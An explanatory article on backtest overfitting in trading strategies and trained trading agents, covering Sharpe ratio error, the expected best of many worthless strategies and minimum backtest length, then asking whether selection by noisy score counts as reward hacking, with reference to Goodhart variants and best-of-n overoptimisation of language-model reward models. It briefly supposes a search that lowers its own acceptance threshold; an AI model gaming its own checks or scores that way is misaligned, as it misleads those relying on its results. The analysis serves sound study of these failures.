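# Backtest overfitting as reward hacking by selection, and the deflated Sharpe ratio

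## Backtests, Sharpe ratios and trained trading agents

Backtest overfitting is the mistake of choosing a trading strategy for its performance on historical data when part of that performance was luck. Anyone who tries enough strategies on the same years of prices will find some that would have made money, even if none of them will make money next year. Finance researchers have developed several corrections, including the deflated Sharpe ratio, which lowers a strategy's score to account for how many strategies were tried. Artificial intelligence has a related problem called reward hacking, where a system raises a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Both problems can occur together when the trading strategies are themselves trained programs.

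A backtest is a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on historical market data. For example, a simple strategy is to hold, each day, the 15 stocks that have risen most over the past 60 days. To backtest it, a program steps through the price record one day at a time, ranks the stocks, simulates the trades needed to match the ranking and deducts trading costs. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, ran this rule on 103 established Taiwanese companies from January 2025 to July 2026. It returned 308%, compared with 240% for buying all 103 in equal amounts and holding them.

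The idea of buying recent winners gives no reason to prefer a 60-day lookback, though. Lin and colleagues also tried lookbacks of 5, 10, 20, 40, 120 and 250 days. For each of the seven lookbacks, they tested re-ranking the stocks daily and every eleven trading days, which gave fourteen versions of the strategy. The best version (20 days, re-ranked daily) beat buy-and-hold by 424 percentage points, and the worst trailed it by 31. The same 20-day rule had lost to buy-and-hold in 2022 and again in 2024. Lin and colleagues reported all fourteen results to check that their finding did not depend on one lookback, but someone selling a fund could report only the best one.

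Fourteen is small by the field's standards. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, wrote that analysts can backtest millions, if not billions, of strategies, using optimisers to find the parameters with the best simulated historical performance. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, remarks that many more technically skilled people would be rich if computing power reliably produced good strategies. The winning strategies score well on the data used to build or choose them (in-sample data), but often do worse on other data (out-of-sample data).

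### The Sharpe ratio and its error

Raw return is a poor way to rank candidates, because a trader can double it by borrowing to double the bet. The Sharpe ratio divides the mean return above the risk-free rate (what cash earns safely) by the standard deviation of returns. Doubling the bet doubles both numbers, so the ratio stays the same. The economist William Sharpe, in his list of *Articles and Papers*, calls it a measure of return per unit of risk.

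Suppose a strategy earns 0.04% a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 1%. Its daily Sharpe ratio is 0.04. Over a year of 252 trading days, the mean return grows by a factor of 252, but the standard deviation grows only by √252 because good and bad days partly cancel. The annualised ratio is 0.04 × √252, or about 0.63. For hourly returns, *The Sharpe Ratio* (Gundersen, 2022) gives a multiplier of √(24 × 252). Annualising puts strategies that trade at different speeds on the same scale.

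The square-root rule is accurate only if each day's return is unrelated to the last. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that multiplying monthly ratios by √12 is correct only in special circumstances, and that positive correlation between successive months' returns could make a hedge fund's annual ratio look as much as 65% too high. The rule also depends on using the right number of trading days. *M3FT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on cryptocurrency perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. These trade every day of the year, and the data cover every calendar day, but the paper annualises with √252. Using √365 would move every ratio in the paper about a fifth further from zero. The choice doesn't affect rankings within the paper, but it would distort a comparison with a stock strategy.

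The larger difficulty is that a measured Sharpe ratio is an estimate from a limited record. When the true ratio is small, as daily ratios nearly always are, the standard error of a ratio measured on n days is about 1/√n. Annualising multiplies that by √252, which gives √(252/n). Since n/252 is the length of the record in years, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. Monthly returns give the same answer, so the estimate improves only with a longer record, and measuring returns more often over the same five years does not help.

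For a five-year backtest, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is 1/√5, or about 0.45. About one in six worthless strategies, meaning those with a true ratio of zero, will therefore show a ratio more than one standard error above zero, or above 0.45.

| Length of record | Standard error of the annualised ratio | Chance that a worthless strategy shows a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 31% |
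| 1 year | 1.0 | 16% |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 8% |
| 5 years | 0.45 | 1.3% |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.1% |

Pav puts the usual length of a backtest at between one and ten years. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which many investors would be glad to own, needs sixteen years of data before that ratio is two standard errors above zero. Most backtests are therefore too short to distinguish such a strategy from a worthless one, even when only one strategy has been tested.

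The one-in-six figure is the chance that a worthless strategy shows a Sharpe ratio above 0.45. It is easily confused with the chance that a strategy showing such a ratio is worthless, which depends on how many of the strategies people try are any good. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors in using the ratio, along with assuming normally distributed returns and ignoring the length of the sample.

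Normality matters because real returns often depart from a normal distribution in ways that increase the error in the measured Sharpe ratio. For example, a strategy that sells insurance against market crashes makes a little money on most days and loses a lot on a few, a pattern called negative skewness. If the backtest contains no crash, the average return is too high and the standard deviation too low, and both errors raise the ratio. Two crashes in the backtest have the opposite effect. The measured ratio therefore varies more from sample to sample than it would for a strategy with symmetric returns.

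Fat tails, meaning that extreme days come more often than a bell curve allows, make the standard deviation depend heavily on a handful of days. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, require a longer track record from strategies with these features. In the usual formulas both effects grow with the Sharpe ratio, so they matter most for the strategies that look best. The formulas also have limits. Opdyke (2007), in *Comparing Sharpe ratios*, notes evidence that for some instruments the measured fatness of the tails never stabilizes as the record gets longer, and a crash that comes once a decade is too rare for any large-sample formula to handle well.

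### An agent that learns to trade

A person wrote the momentum rule, which had two parameters. A reinforcement-learning agent has thousands of parameters or more, and a training algorithm sets them by trial and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical agent, which trades ten cryptocurrencies. At each step the agent receives 81 numbers: the cash in its account, its holding of each coin, each coin's price, and six market indicators per coin, such as trading volume. It then outputs one number per coin, which is positive to buy, negative to sell and zero to hold.

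The simulated market then looks up the next prices in the historical record, updates the account and returns a reward, which is the change in the portfolio's value minus a 0.3% fee on the amount traded. If the agent buys $1,000 of a coin that then rises 1%, its reward is the $10 gain minus a $3 fee, or $7. An episode is one full pass through the record. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights (the parameters of the agent's neural network) so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In effect, the agent trains inside a backtest, and the replayed prices never react to its orders.

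The seed is one of three things besides the data that determine which agent training produces. It is the number that starts a training run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights, and changing it gives a different trained agent, sometimes a very different one. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) reports a baseline trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, that had a Sharpe ratio of +1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another, using the same training configuration and held-out period. Even runs with the same seed may produce different agents. Lin and colleagues trained five times from a single seed and got results 390 percentage points apart, which they attributed to variation in the order in which the graphics processor did its arithmetic.

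Developers also get more agents from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The last checkpoint is not always the best, so developers often save several and choose later. The remaining influence is the hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of episodes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to such settings and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something went wrong. Developers respond by running a hyperparameter sweep, in which they train under many settings and keep the best.

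These choices require data that was not used in training, so developers usually split the record into three consecutive periods. Wang and colleagues trained on January 2021 to May 2024, then used the next thirteen months for validation and the thirteen after that for testing. They trained each configuration from four seeds, for at most ten rounds of eight episodes. After each round, they scored the agent on two windows of the validation period, and they stopped a run early if three rounds passed without improvement. They used only the validation results to choose the checkpoint for the test period, and they kept its weights frozen during the test.

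### Training, selection and luck

Trained trading agents go through two separate optimisations, training and selection. Training changes an agent's weights to raise its reward on the training data. In selection, a person or a program scores the finished agents and keeps one, without changing any weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025) describes a system that keeps the two steps separate. Every three months, the system retrains three agents, each with a different algorithm, and then compares their Sharpe ratios over a three-month validation window. The agent with the highest ratio trades for the next quarter.

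The reason for that design is that some agents suit rising markets and others volatile ones. But over three months, each annualised ratio has a standard error of about 2. The agents trade the same stocks over the same weeks, so their ratios share some of that error and are easier to compare than the figure suggests. Still, noise could easily hide a real difference of half a point between two agents. The ensemble method in *FinRL Contests* (2025) uses five-day validation windows, where the standard error is around 7. It discards agents with very low ratios and weights the rest by their scores, so luck also affects the portfolio there, though less abruptly.

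Training and selection can both reward noise as if it were skill. An agent may learn accidental patterns in the training data, which is what Gort and colleagues mean by backtest overfitting. A fresh validation period will tend to expose such an agent. But the validation period has accidental patterns too, and the agent that happens to suit them gets the highest score and is selected.

A simple equation describes what selection has to work with:

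measured score = true value + luck

For Sharpe ratios, Pav models luck as roughly normal noise with the standard error given above. The true value is the ratio a strategy would show over an endless record of the same market. Markets change, so a strategy with a high true value in the past may have a low one next year, and no correction for luck accounts for that. If someone chooses a strategy before seeing any results, luck is as likely to help as to hurt and averages out to about zero, but this isn't true if they choose it because its score was high.

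If two strategies have true Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.3, unrelated returns and five years of data each, the worse one will show the higher measured ratio about 38% of the time. The higher measured ratio, whichever strategy it belongs to, will exceed that strategy's true ratio by 0.24 on average. This excess is selection bias, the amount by which a candidate's score exceeds its true value because the candidate was chosen for that score. It occurs even with two candidates and an honest backtest, and it grows as more candidates are searched. The luck threshold is the highest measured ratio to expect when every candidate is worthless.

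Look-ahead leakage, where a simulation uses information that was not available at the simulated date, can also make a backtest look too good. Lin and colleagues report that 38 of their 103 companies joined the list between April and June 2026, well after the test period had begun, so a trader in January 2025 would not have had that list. On the other 65 companies, the 60-day momentum rule's lead over buy-and-hold fell from 68 points to 58. Their simulation also let every strategy trade at the same closing price it used to make its decision. With a one-day delay, the momentum rule returned 215% instead of 308%, which put it behind buy-and-hold, though part of the drop may come from acting on an older signal. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding at the end of one day and trading at the first price of the next.

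Leakage can inflate a backtest even if it is the only one run. More years of data won't reduce the inflation, because the simulation repeats the same error throughout. Fixing the simulation removes the error but not selection bias. Gort and colleagues also use "leakage" to describe researchers going back and forth between the training and testing periods, which can blur the distinction. This is selection, because the researcher sees the test results and keeps the version that did well, even if no simulated trade uses future prices.

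*M3FT* also contains an example of selection by test return. Its agents saw only past information, and Wang and colleagues did not use the test period to choose checkpoints. But they tested four versions of their system, and the abstract compares rival methods with the version that had the highest test return. That version returned 9.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across its four seeds, while the other three returned between 4% and 6%.

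## The best of many worthless strategies

Selection bias is easiest to calculate when no candidate has any skill, because then the winner's whole score is due to luck. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates the expected score for a researcher who backtests N strategies, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and keeps the one with the highest measured ratio. With one year of data and only ten strategies, the winner's expected ratio is 1.57.

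### The expected maximum

A worthless strategy's measured Sharpe ratio over y years of data is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√y. Multiplying the ratio by √y turns it into a standard normal draw. For any record length, the average best ratio among N independent worthless strategies is therefore roughly the average value of the largest of N independent standard normal draws, divided by √y.

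Write M for the largest draw, and Φ(x) for the probability that a single draw is at most x. M is at most x only if all N draws are. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

P(M ≤ x) = Φ(x)^N

For example, a single draw falls below 2 with probability 0.977, but 100 draws all fall below 2 with probability only about 0.10. So in about nine searches out of ten, at least one of 100 worthless strategies will score at least two standard errors above zero, roughly the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

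That formula is exact, but it gives no simple expression for the average of M when N is large. To approximate the average, start with the level a that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, so that one draw in N lies above it on average:

a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, takes a probability and returns the value that a draw falls below with that probability. For N = 100, a is 2.33.

The next quantity is how quickly the tail thins out above a. Let b be the extra distance over which the chance of exceeding the level falls by a further factor of e (about 2.718):

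b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) − a

For N = 100, b is 0.35. In this region the normal tail shrinks almost exponentially, so a draw exceeds a + bt with probability of about e^(−t)/N, where t counts steps of length b. Putting that into the exact formula gives:

P(M ≤ a + bt) ≈ (1 − e^(−t)/N)^N ≈ exp(−e^(−t))

The last step holds because (1 − c/N)^N approaches e^(−c) as N grows. The result is the Gumbel distribution, which hydrologists also use for the highest river level in a year. The mean of t under this distribution is γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. The average of M is therefore about a + γb, and substituting for a and b gives the formula in the paper:

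K(N) = (1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

For N = 100 this is 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35, or 2.53. The true average is 2.51, so the approximation is good enough. Under pure noise, the luck threshold SR0 is K(N)/√y.

| Worthless strategies tried (N) | K(N) | Luck threshold, 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
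| 10,000 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

The best of 100 worthless strategies should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.13 over five years, more than twice the 0.5 that many investors would be happy with.

K(N) grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln N). Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 raises it by only about half. But the number of configurations grows very fast as a strategy gets more complicated. Bailey and colleagues note that a rule with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, enough for an expected best ratio above 2.6 on one year of data. *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to evolve trading systems, uses the growth rate of K(N) to explain what it calls "backtest hacking". Its illustration is the Sharpe ratio, but the argument applies to any score used for selection.

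Shortening the return record raises the luck threshold much faster than adding trials does. When *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated its planned strategies, it had 139 days of test data and 545 recorded trials. Its luck threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or more than 4 annualised, and none of its strategies came close.

Forgetting to divide by √y causes the opposite problem on long records. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026), which proposes a robustness grade for backtests, describes an earlier benchmark that treated every backtest as one year long. In simulations, pure-noise strategies fell further below that benchmark as their histories lengthened, eventually by 7.5 standard errors. With the correct scaling, longer histories did not make them look more or less convincing.

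### How long a backtest has to be

The same formula gives the amount of data a search needs. Suppose an investor wants a measured Sharpe ratio of E to be more than the expected best of N worthless strategies. Setting K(N)/√y equal to E and solving for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

y = (K(N)/E)²

The paper's example takes E = 1 and 45 independent configurations. K(45) is 2.236, which squares to 5.0, so 45 configurations require five years of data. Two years of data are enough for only seven configurations, while 1,000 require 10.6 years and 10,000 require 14.9. The paper also gives an easier formula, 2 ln(N)/E², which always overestimates the required length. For 45 configurations it gives 7.6 years.

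With 45 worthless configurations tested on five years of data, the chance that at least one shows a ratio above 1 is 1 − Φ(√5)^45, or about 44%. It takes around 235 configurations for the chance to reach 95%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless one with a ratio of 1. The luck threshold is an average, so the best worthless strategy will often fall below it.

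People who treat the minimum length as a safe limit accept a 44% chance of a false winner, which is far too high for most purposes. Keeping that chance to 5% would allow only four configurations. The paper calls the minimum length necessary but not sufficient.

Byrnes (2015) therefore proposed a stricter threshold in *Extreme Value Theory and Backtest Overfitting in Finance*, the ratio that the best worthless strategy would stay below 95% of the time. Byrnes calculated it from the Gumbel distribution and got 3.82 for ten strategies on one year of data. Solving Φ(x)^10 = 0.95 directly gives 2.57, so using the published figure would mean rejecting many good strategies. The Gumbel approximation is decent for the average of M but converges slowly in the tails, as Byrnes acknowledges, and the exact formula is no harder to use.

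Any such bar also makes real skill harder to detect, because good strategies have to clear it too. In the simulations in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, the median grade of searches that contained a good strategy fell from 0.37 at 20 trials to 0.016 at 5,000. Searches of pure noise had median grades of 0.011 or less, so at 5,000 trials the two kinds of search were almost indistinguishable.

An investor who doesn't know N can't do any of these calculations. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding N to an old fraud. A manager emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. The manager then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats this each month with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. They would not be impressed if they knew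 about the other 10,230 people. Bailey and colleagues think most analysts who leave out their failed backtests sincerely believe in the surviving one, but the omission still misleads the investor.

### A seasonal strategy fitted to a random walk

Many funds look for calendar effects, such as a time of the month when prices tend to rise. To show how easily a search can find one, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, from a random walk. In a random walk, each price change is independent of the past, so no calendar rule can predict the changes.

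They then searched for the best monthly trading rule. Each rule had four settings: the business day of the month on which to enter, the number of days to hold, the loss that would trigger an early exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. That made 8,800 combinations. The best one entered on the eleventh business day and held for four days, with an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.27. They also applied the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which tests one strategy against a chosen benchmark and allows for skewness and fat tails. Against a benchmark of zero, the result looked significant at the 1% level.

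The mistake was to test the winner as if it were the only rule tried. For 8,800 independent rules over four years, the luck threshold is about 1.9, so the winner's ratio of 1.27 is unremarkable. It falls below the threshold because the rules were far from independent. For example, entering on day 11 and holding for four days earns nearly the same returns as holding for five. The best of about 100 independent rules would be expected to reach 1.27, although a single random series gives only a very rough estimate of the equivalent number.

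An online tool repeats this kind of search and then tests the winning rule on a second random walk. Bailey, Ger and colleagues report in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that the winner does poorly there in most runs. Byrnes ran a similar search and got a ratio of 1.91 in-sample and −0.21 out-of-sample.

### Why the winner usually falls to zero, and when it falls further

On pure noise, the winner's expected Sharpe ratio on new data is zero, because the new returns are independent of the in-sample returns used to choose it. Bailey and colleagues checked this by simulating random walks, splitting each in half and choosing the one with the highest ratio in the first half. The winners' first-half ratios centred on 1.7. Their second-half ratios ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5 and centred on zero. An investor who traded the winner would still lose the trading costs, and might lose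 a lot more by borrowing to make a larger bet on the strength of the 1.7 ratio.

The expected ratio is negative before costs only if past gains make future losses more likely. Bailey and colleagues give two conditions under which this happens.

Suppose every strategy has the same average return over the whole record, say zero. A strategy that gains 0.05% a day in the first half must then lose 0.05% a day in the second, so if all the strategies are equally volatile, the best in the first half must be the worst in the second. When this condition was imposed on random walks by subtracting each one's overall average, the winners' out-of-sample ratios turned negative. No live market works like this, because the subtraction requires knowing the second half in advance. But a researcher could create the effect by accident by centring returns over the full record before splitting it.

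The other condition is mean reversion, where a strategy's cumulative profit tends to drift back to a long-run level. In the paper's example, with that level set at zero:

profit today = 0.995 × profit yesterday + new noise

If a strategy is 10 points ahead, its expected lead after 138 days is only 5 points, because 0.995^138 is about one half. The strategy with the best backtest has probably drifted far above its long-run level, so it has the largest expected decline.

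The paper concludes from these cases that good backtest performance, when nobody has controlled for overfitting, "is an indicator of negative future results." The simulations support this only for strategies whose profits revert to the mean. The authors argue that real strategies do this because most hedge-fund performance is serially correlated. But the correlation Lo warned about in monthly hedge-fund returns was positive, so a good month tends to precede another good month. That is the opposite of mean reversion, at least over short periods. Without specific evidence of mean reversion, the better forecast for a worthless strategy is a return of zero minus costs.

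### Independence, equal variance and normality

The assumption of independence matters most in practice. Strategies that hold similar positions tend to be lucky at the same time, so a hundred of them offer fewer than a hundred separate chances. If every pair has a correlation of 0.75, the best strategy's expected gain from luck is half what it would be if the strategies were independent, and as Pav notes, it disappears as the correlation approaches 1. Using the raw count of trials therefore sets the threshold too high when the trials are correlated.

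The formula also assumes every measured ratio has the same standard error. Differences in record length break this assumption, though differences in volatility don't, because the Sharpe ratio already divides by volatility. Suppose 50 worthless strategies have ten years of data and 50 have one. The winner will nearly always come from the one-year group, and its ratio will average about 2.3. A threshold based on the average variance of all 100 would be about 1.9, which is too low.

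Assuming that Sharpe ratios are normally distributed is less of a problem than it first appears. Daily returns have fat tails, and Byrnes argues that Sharpe ratios should therefore have them too, which would make the expected maximum grow much faster with N. But an extreme day raises the standard deviation as well as the mean. If a strategy earns nothing for n − 1 days and makes a huge gain on the remaining one, its daily Sharpe ratio is about 1/√n. That is one standard error however large the gain, so a single lucky day can't produce a ratio three or four standard errors above zero.

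Skewness is more dangerous because, if the record contains no crash, a search that includes many strategies that sell crash insurance will tend to pick one of them. The normal approximation is also least accurate far out in the tail, where the winner of a large search lies.

Finally, all the strategies must have the same true ratio. If that ratio is 0.3 instead of zero, the expected best rises by 0.3. If true ratios differ, the winner probably owes some of its score to skill, and K(N)/√y no longer measures its luck. Pav simulated subtracting K(N)/√y from the winner's measured ratio and found that the result was too low on average when the true ratios followed a normal distribution. The luck threshold is more useful as a benchmark for the winner to beat than as a correction, and Bailey and López de Prado use it as a benchmark in the deflated Sharpe ratio.

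## When choosing by a noisy score is reward hacking

Whether choosing the best of many worthless strategies counts as reward hacking depends partly on the definition and partly on whether some candidates' scores are noisier than others. The choice resembles reward hacking because it raises the measured Sharpe ratio and gains the investor nothing. However, no program manipulated its score, and the search didn't make the choice any worse, because all the strategies were equally worthless.

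### Formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy reward, which is what the system optimises. A policy is a rule for acting, such as a trading strategy, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of available policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

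J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer the second. If the owner also rewards the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another that the owner would prefer, so the reward is unhackable.

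Because J is an average, the definition can be applied to a backtest in two ways. The proxy can be the average Sharpe ratio over every history the market might have produced, in which case luck cancels out and an honestly run backtest ranks strategies correctly. Or it can be the Sharpe ratio on the one history that exists, which includes luck. Two strategies with true ratios of 0.5 and 0.3 rank in the wrong order in 38% of five-year histories, and the rewards are hackable in each of those. The second reading seems closer to practice, since a search uses only one history. But with many candidates, some pair will almost always be in the wrong order, so the rewards would be hackable in nearly every search.

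Other definitions depend on how the optimised policy performs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. For a strategy search, a natural base policy is picking a candidate at random. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) say hacking begins when stronger optimisation starts to lower the true reward while still raising the proxy reward. A search could pass that point and still earn more true reward than a random pick.

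### The case for the label

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. This is the same equation as measured score = true value + luck. Selection alone produces the effect, even when no one intends it.

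In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a strategy might take positions so large that its own orders move prices. In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the relationship, as when building many windmills alters the wind speeds that justified them. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals, such as a fund seller who hides failed backtests or a search that learns to lower its own acceptance threshold.

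Decision analysts know the regressional kind as the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for choices between business projects. Even if each project's estimated value is right on average, the estimate for the chosen project will be too high on average. Checking the estimates one at a time would not reveal this bias.

Machine learning researchers already apply the term reward hacking to selection alone. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses "inference-time reward hacking" for a drop in quality "caused entirely by the selection budget", since no weights change. If that counts, it seems that choosing among finished trading agents should too.

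*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the goal includes performance on new ones. A backtest is this kind of proxy because it scores a trading strategy on a finite set of samples.

### What happened in best-of-n experiments

Gao and colleagues also measured the effect. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n and checked its gold score.

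The gold score rose at first and later fell. They described the curve with the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d grows with the amount of selection (d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n) and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still predicted well.

Noise alone can't explain the fall, at least in the simplest model. If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which heavy selection finds answers unlike those the proxy model was trained on.

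Later work showed that the shape of the noise matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful, and prove that which one applies depends on the tails of the error. Gui and colleagues analysed best-of-n with bounded true rewards. With normal noise, the quality of the chosen answer keeps improving as n grows. With heavy-tailed noise, it eventually falls back to that of a random answer, because an extreme score becomes evidence only of an extreme error. If bad answers have noisier scores than good ones, even normal noise can make the chosen answer worse than a random one.

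In their tests on public data, Gui and colleagues found few failures, all in code generation. But the data had only 32 answers per question, so the tests couldn't show what happens with the thousands that Gao and colleagues used.

Heavy tails do less harm to Sharpe ratios than to raw profit. Unequal noise is a much more realistic problem for trading strategies.

### If the noise is equal, the top scorer is still the best bet

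Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of a pool of strategies are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and every strategy has five years of data. The variance of the true ratios is 0.09, and the variance due to luck is 1/5, or 0.2. True differences therefore account for 0.09/0.29, or 31%, of the variance in measured ratios, and a strategy's expected true ratio is 0.31 times its measured one.

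| Strategies tried | Winner's average measured ratio | Winner's average true ratio | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 0.54 | 1.20 |

A wider search exaggerates the winner's performance more, but it also finds better strategies. No other rule based on the same scores would choose better on average. Subtracting the same allowance for luck from every score wouldn't change the ranking, and Gençay (2026) points out in *Can a search hold its own bar?* that a common threshold affects only whether the search accepts the winner. This search isn't reward hacking under the definitions given in *Correlated Proxies* and by Khalaf and colleagues.

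Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, reach a similar conclusion about online experiments, where a company tests several versions of something and adopts the best. They distinguish the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, the company's loss from not adopting the truly best version. In their simulations, methods that corrected the estimate often reduced its error, but when the versions really differed, choosing by the uncorrected score gave the lowest regret. One such method uses one part of the data to choose and another to estimate, which leaves less data for choosing.

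The exaggeration can persist even when the choice is usually right. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper gives figures for three options whose estimates each have a standard error of 1. If the true values are equal, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. If they are spaced 2 apart, the best option wins 92% of the time, but the average excess is still 0.21.

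So the case against the label is strong when an investor only wants to pick one strategy. It weakens when the investor also uses the score for something else, such as deciding how much to bet. The Kelly criterion, a rule for maximizing long-run growth, sets the bet in proportion to the expected Sharpe ratio. Betting more than twice the right amount loses money in the long run, even with a real edge. Someone who took the winner's 1.35 at face value when its expected true ratio was 0.42 would bet more than three times the right amount, and would lose money despite having chosen the right strategy.

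### Where the choice itself goes wrong

The choice can go wrong when some scores are noisier than others. The remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average of the pool, with noisier scores pulled further. *SAGE* (2026), which searches for better prompts for language models, applies it to the winner of each round. If the pool's average true ratio is zero, the formula is

expected true ratio = measured ratio × τ²/(τ² + s²)

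where τ is the standard deviation of true ratios across the pool and s is the standard error of this candidate's ratio. Take τ = 0.3 again, and compare two strategies:

- Strategy A has a measured ratio of 2.0 over one year. Its s² is 1, so the multiplier is 0.09/1.09, or 0.083, and its expected true ratio is about 0.17.
- Strategy B has a measured ratio of 1.0 over five years. Its s² is 0.2, so the multiplier is 0.31, and its expected true ratio is about 0.31.

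Choosing the higher score means choosing A, which is the worse bet. B has about a 65% chance of being better, and A would need a one-year Sharpe ratio of almost 3.8 to be as good a bet as B.

The answer depends on τ, which the investor has to estimate. If true ratios varied by more than about 0.77, A would be the better choice, because a true ratio near 2 would be more plausible. Few people believe that skill varies that much among strategies from an automated search, but it might among established funds.

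A bigger search can give a worse result than a smaller one when it mixes long and short records. Suppose an investor has 50 strategies with ten years of data each, and τ is 0.3. The top scorer's true ratio averages 0.46. The investor then adds 50 strategies from the same distribution with only one year of data each. As with worthless strategies, the top scorer now nearly always has a one-year record, and its true ratio averages only about 0.19. The measured ratio rises from about 1.0 to about 2.3 while the true ratio falls by more than half, which meets the definition by Khalaf and colleagues. The top scorer is still better on average than a random pick, whose true ratio averages zero, so the result doesn't meet the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

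When the highest score wins, a very precise score is a disadvantage. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, imagines ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them, one of whom knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all underestimate the value, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, a strategy with a very long record is unlikely to rank first among many equally good strategies with short records.

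Ranking by the shrunken ratios fixes this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat and advises "just use Bayes", while Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. Both are right, because shrinkage gives the best ranking the data allow, yet the winner's raw score will still exceed its true value on average.

### Choosing by profit selects reckless policies

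Unequal noise distorts the choice more when the score is raw profit. Consider 50 trading policies with no skill, each with an expected profit of zero. Half are cautious, with an annual volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 10%, and half are reckless, with 40%. After one year, ignoring compounding, the most profitable cautious policy is up about 20% on average and the most profitable reckless one about 79%. A cautious policy has the highest profit in fewer than one search in a thousand. Even if only five of the 50 are reckless, one of them has the highest profit about four times in five.

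The winning policy's expected profit next year is still zero, but it has a 31% chance of losing more than a fifth of the investor's money, compared with about 2% for a cautious policy. A random pick would therefore probably have given an investor who cares about risk a better policy.

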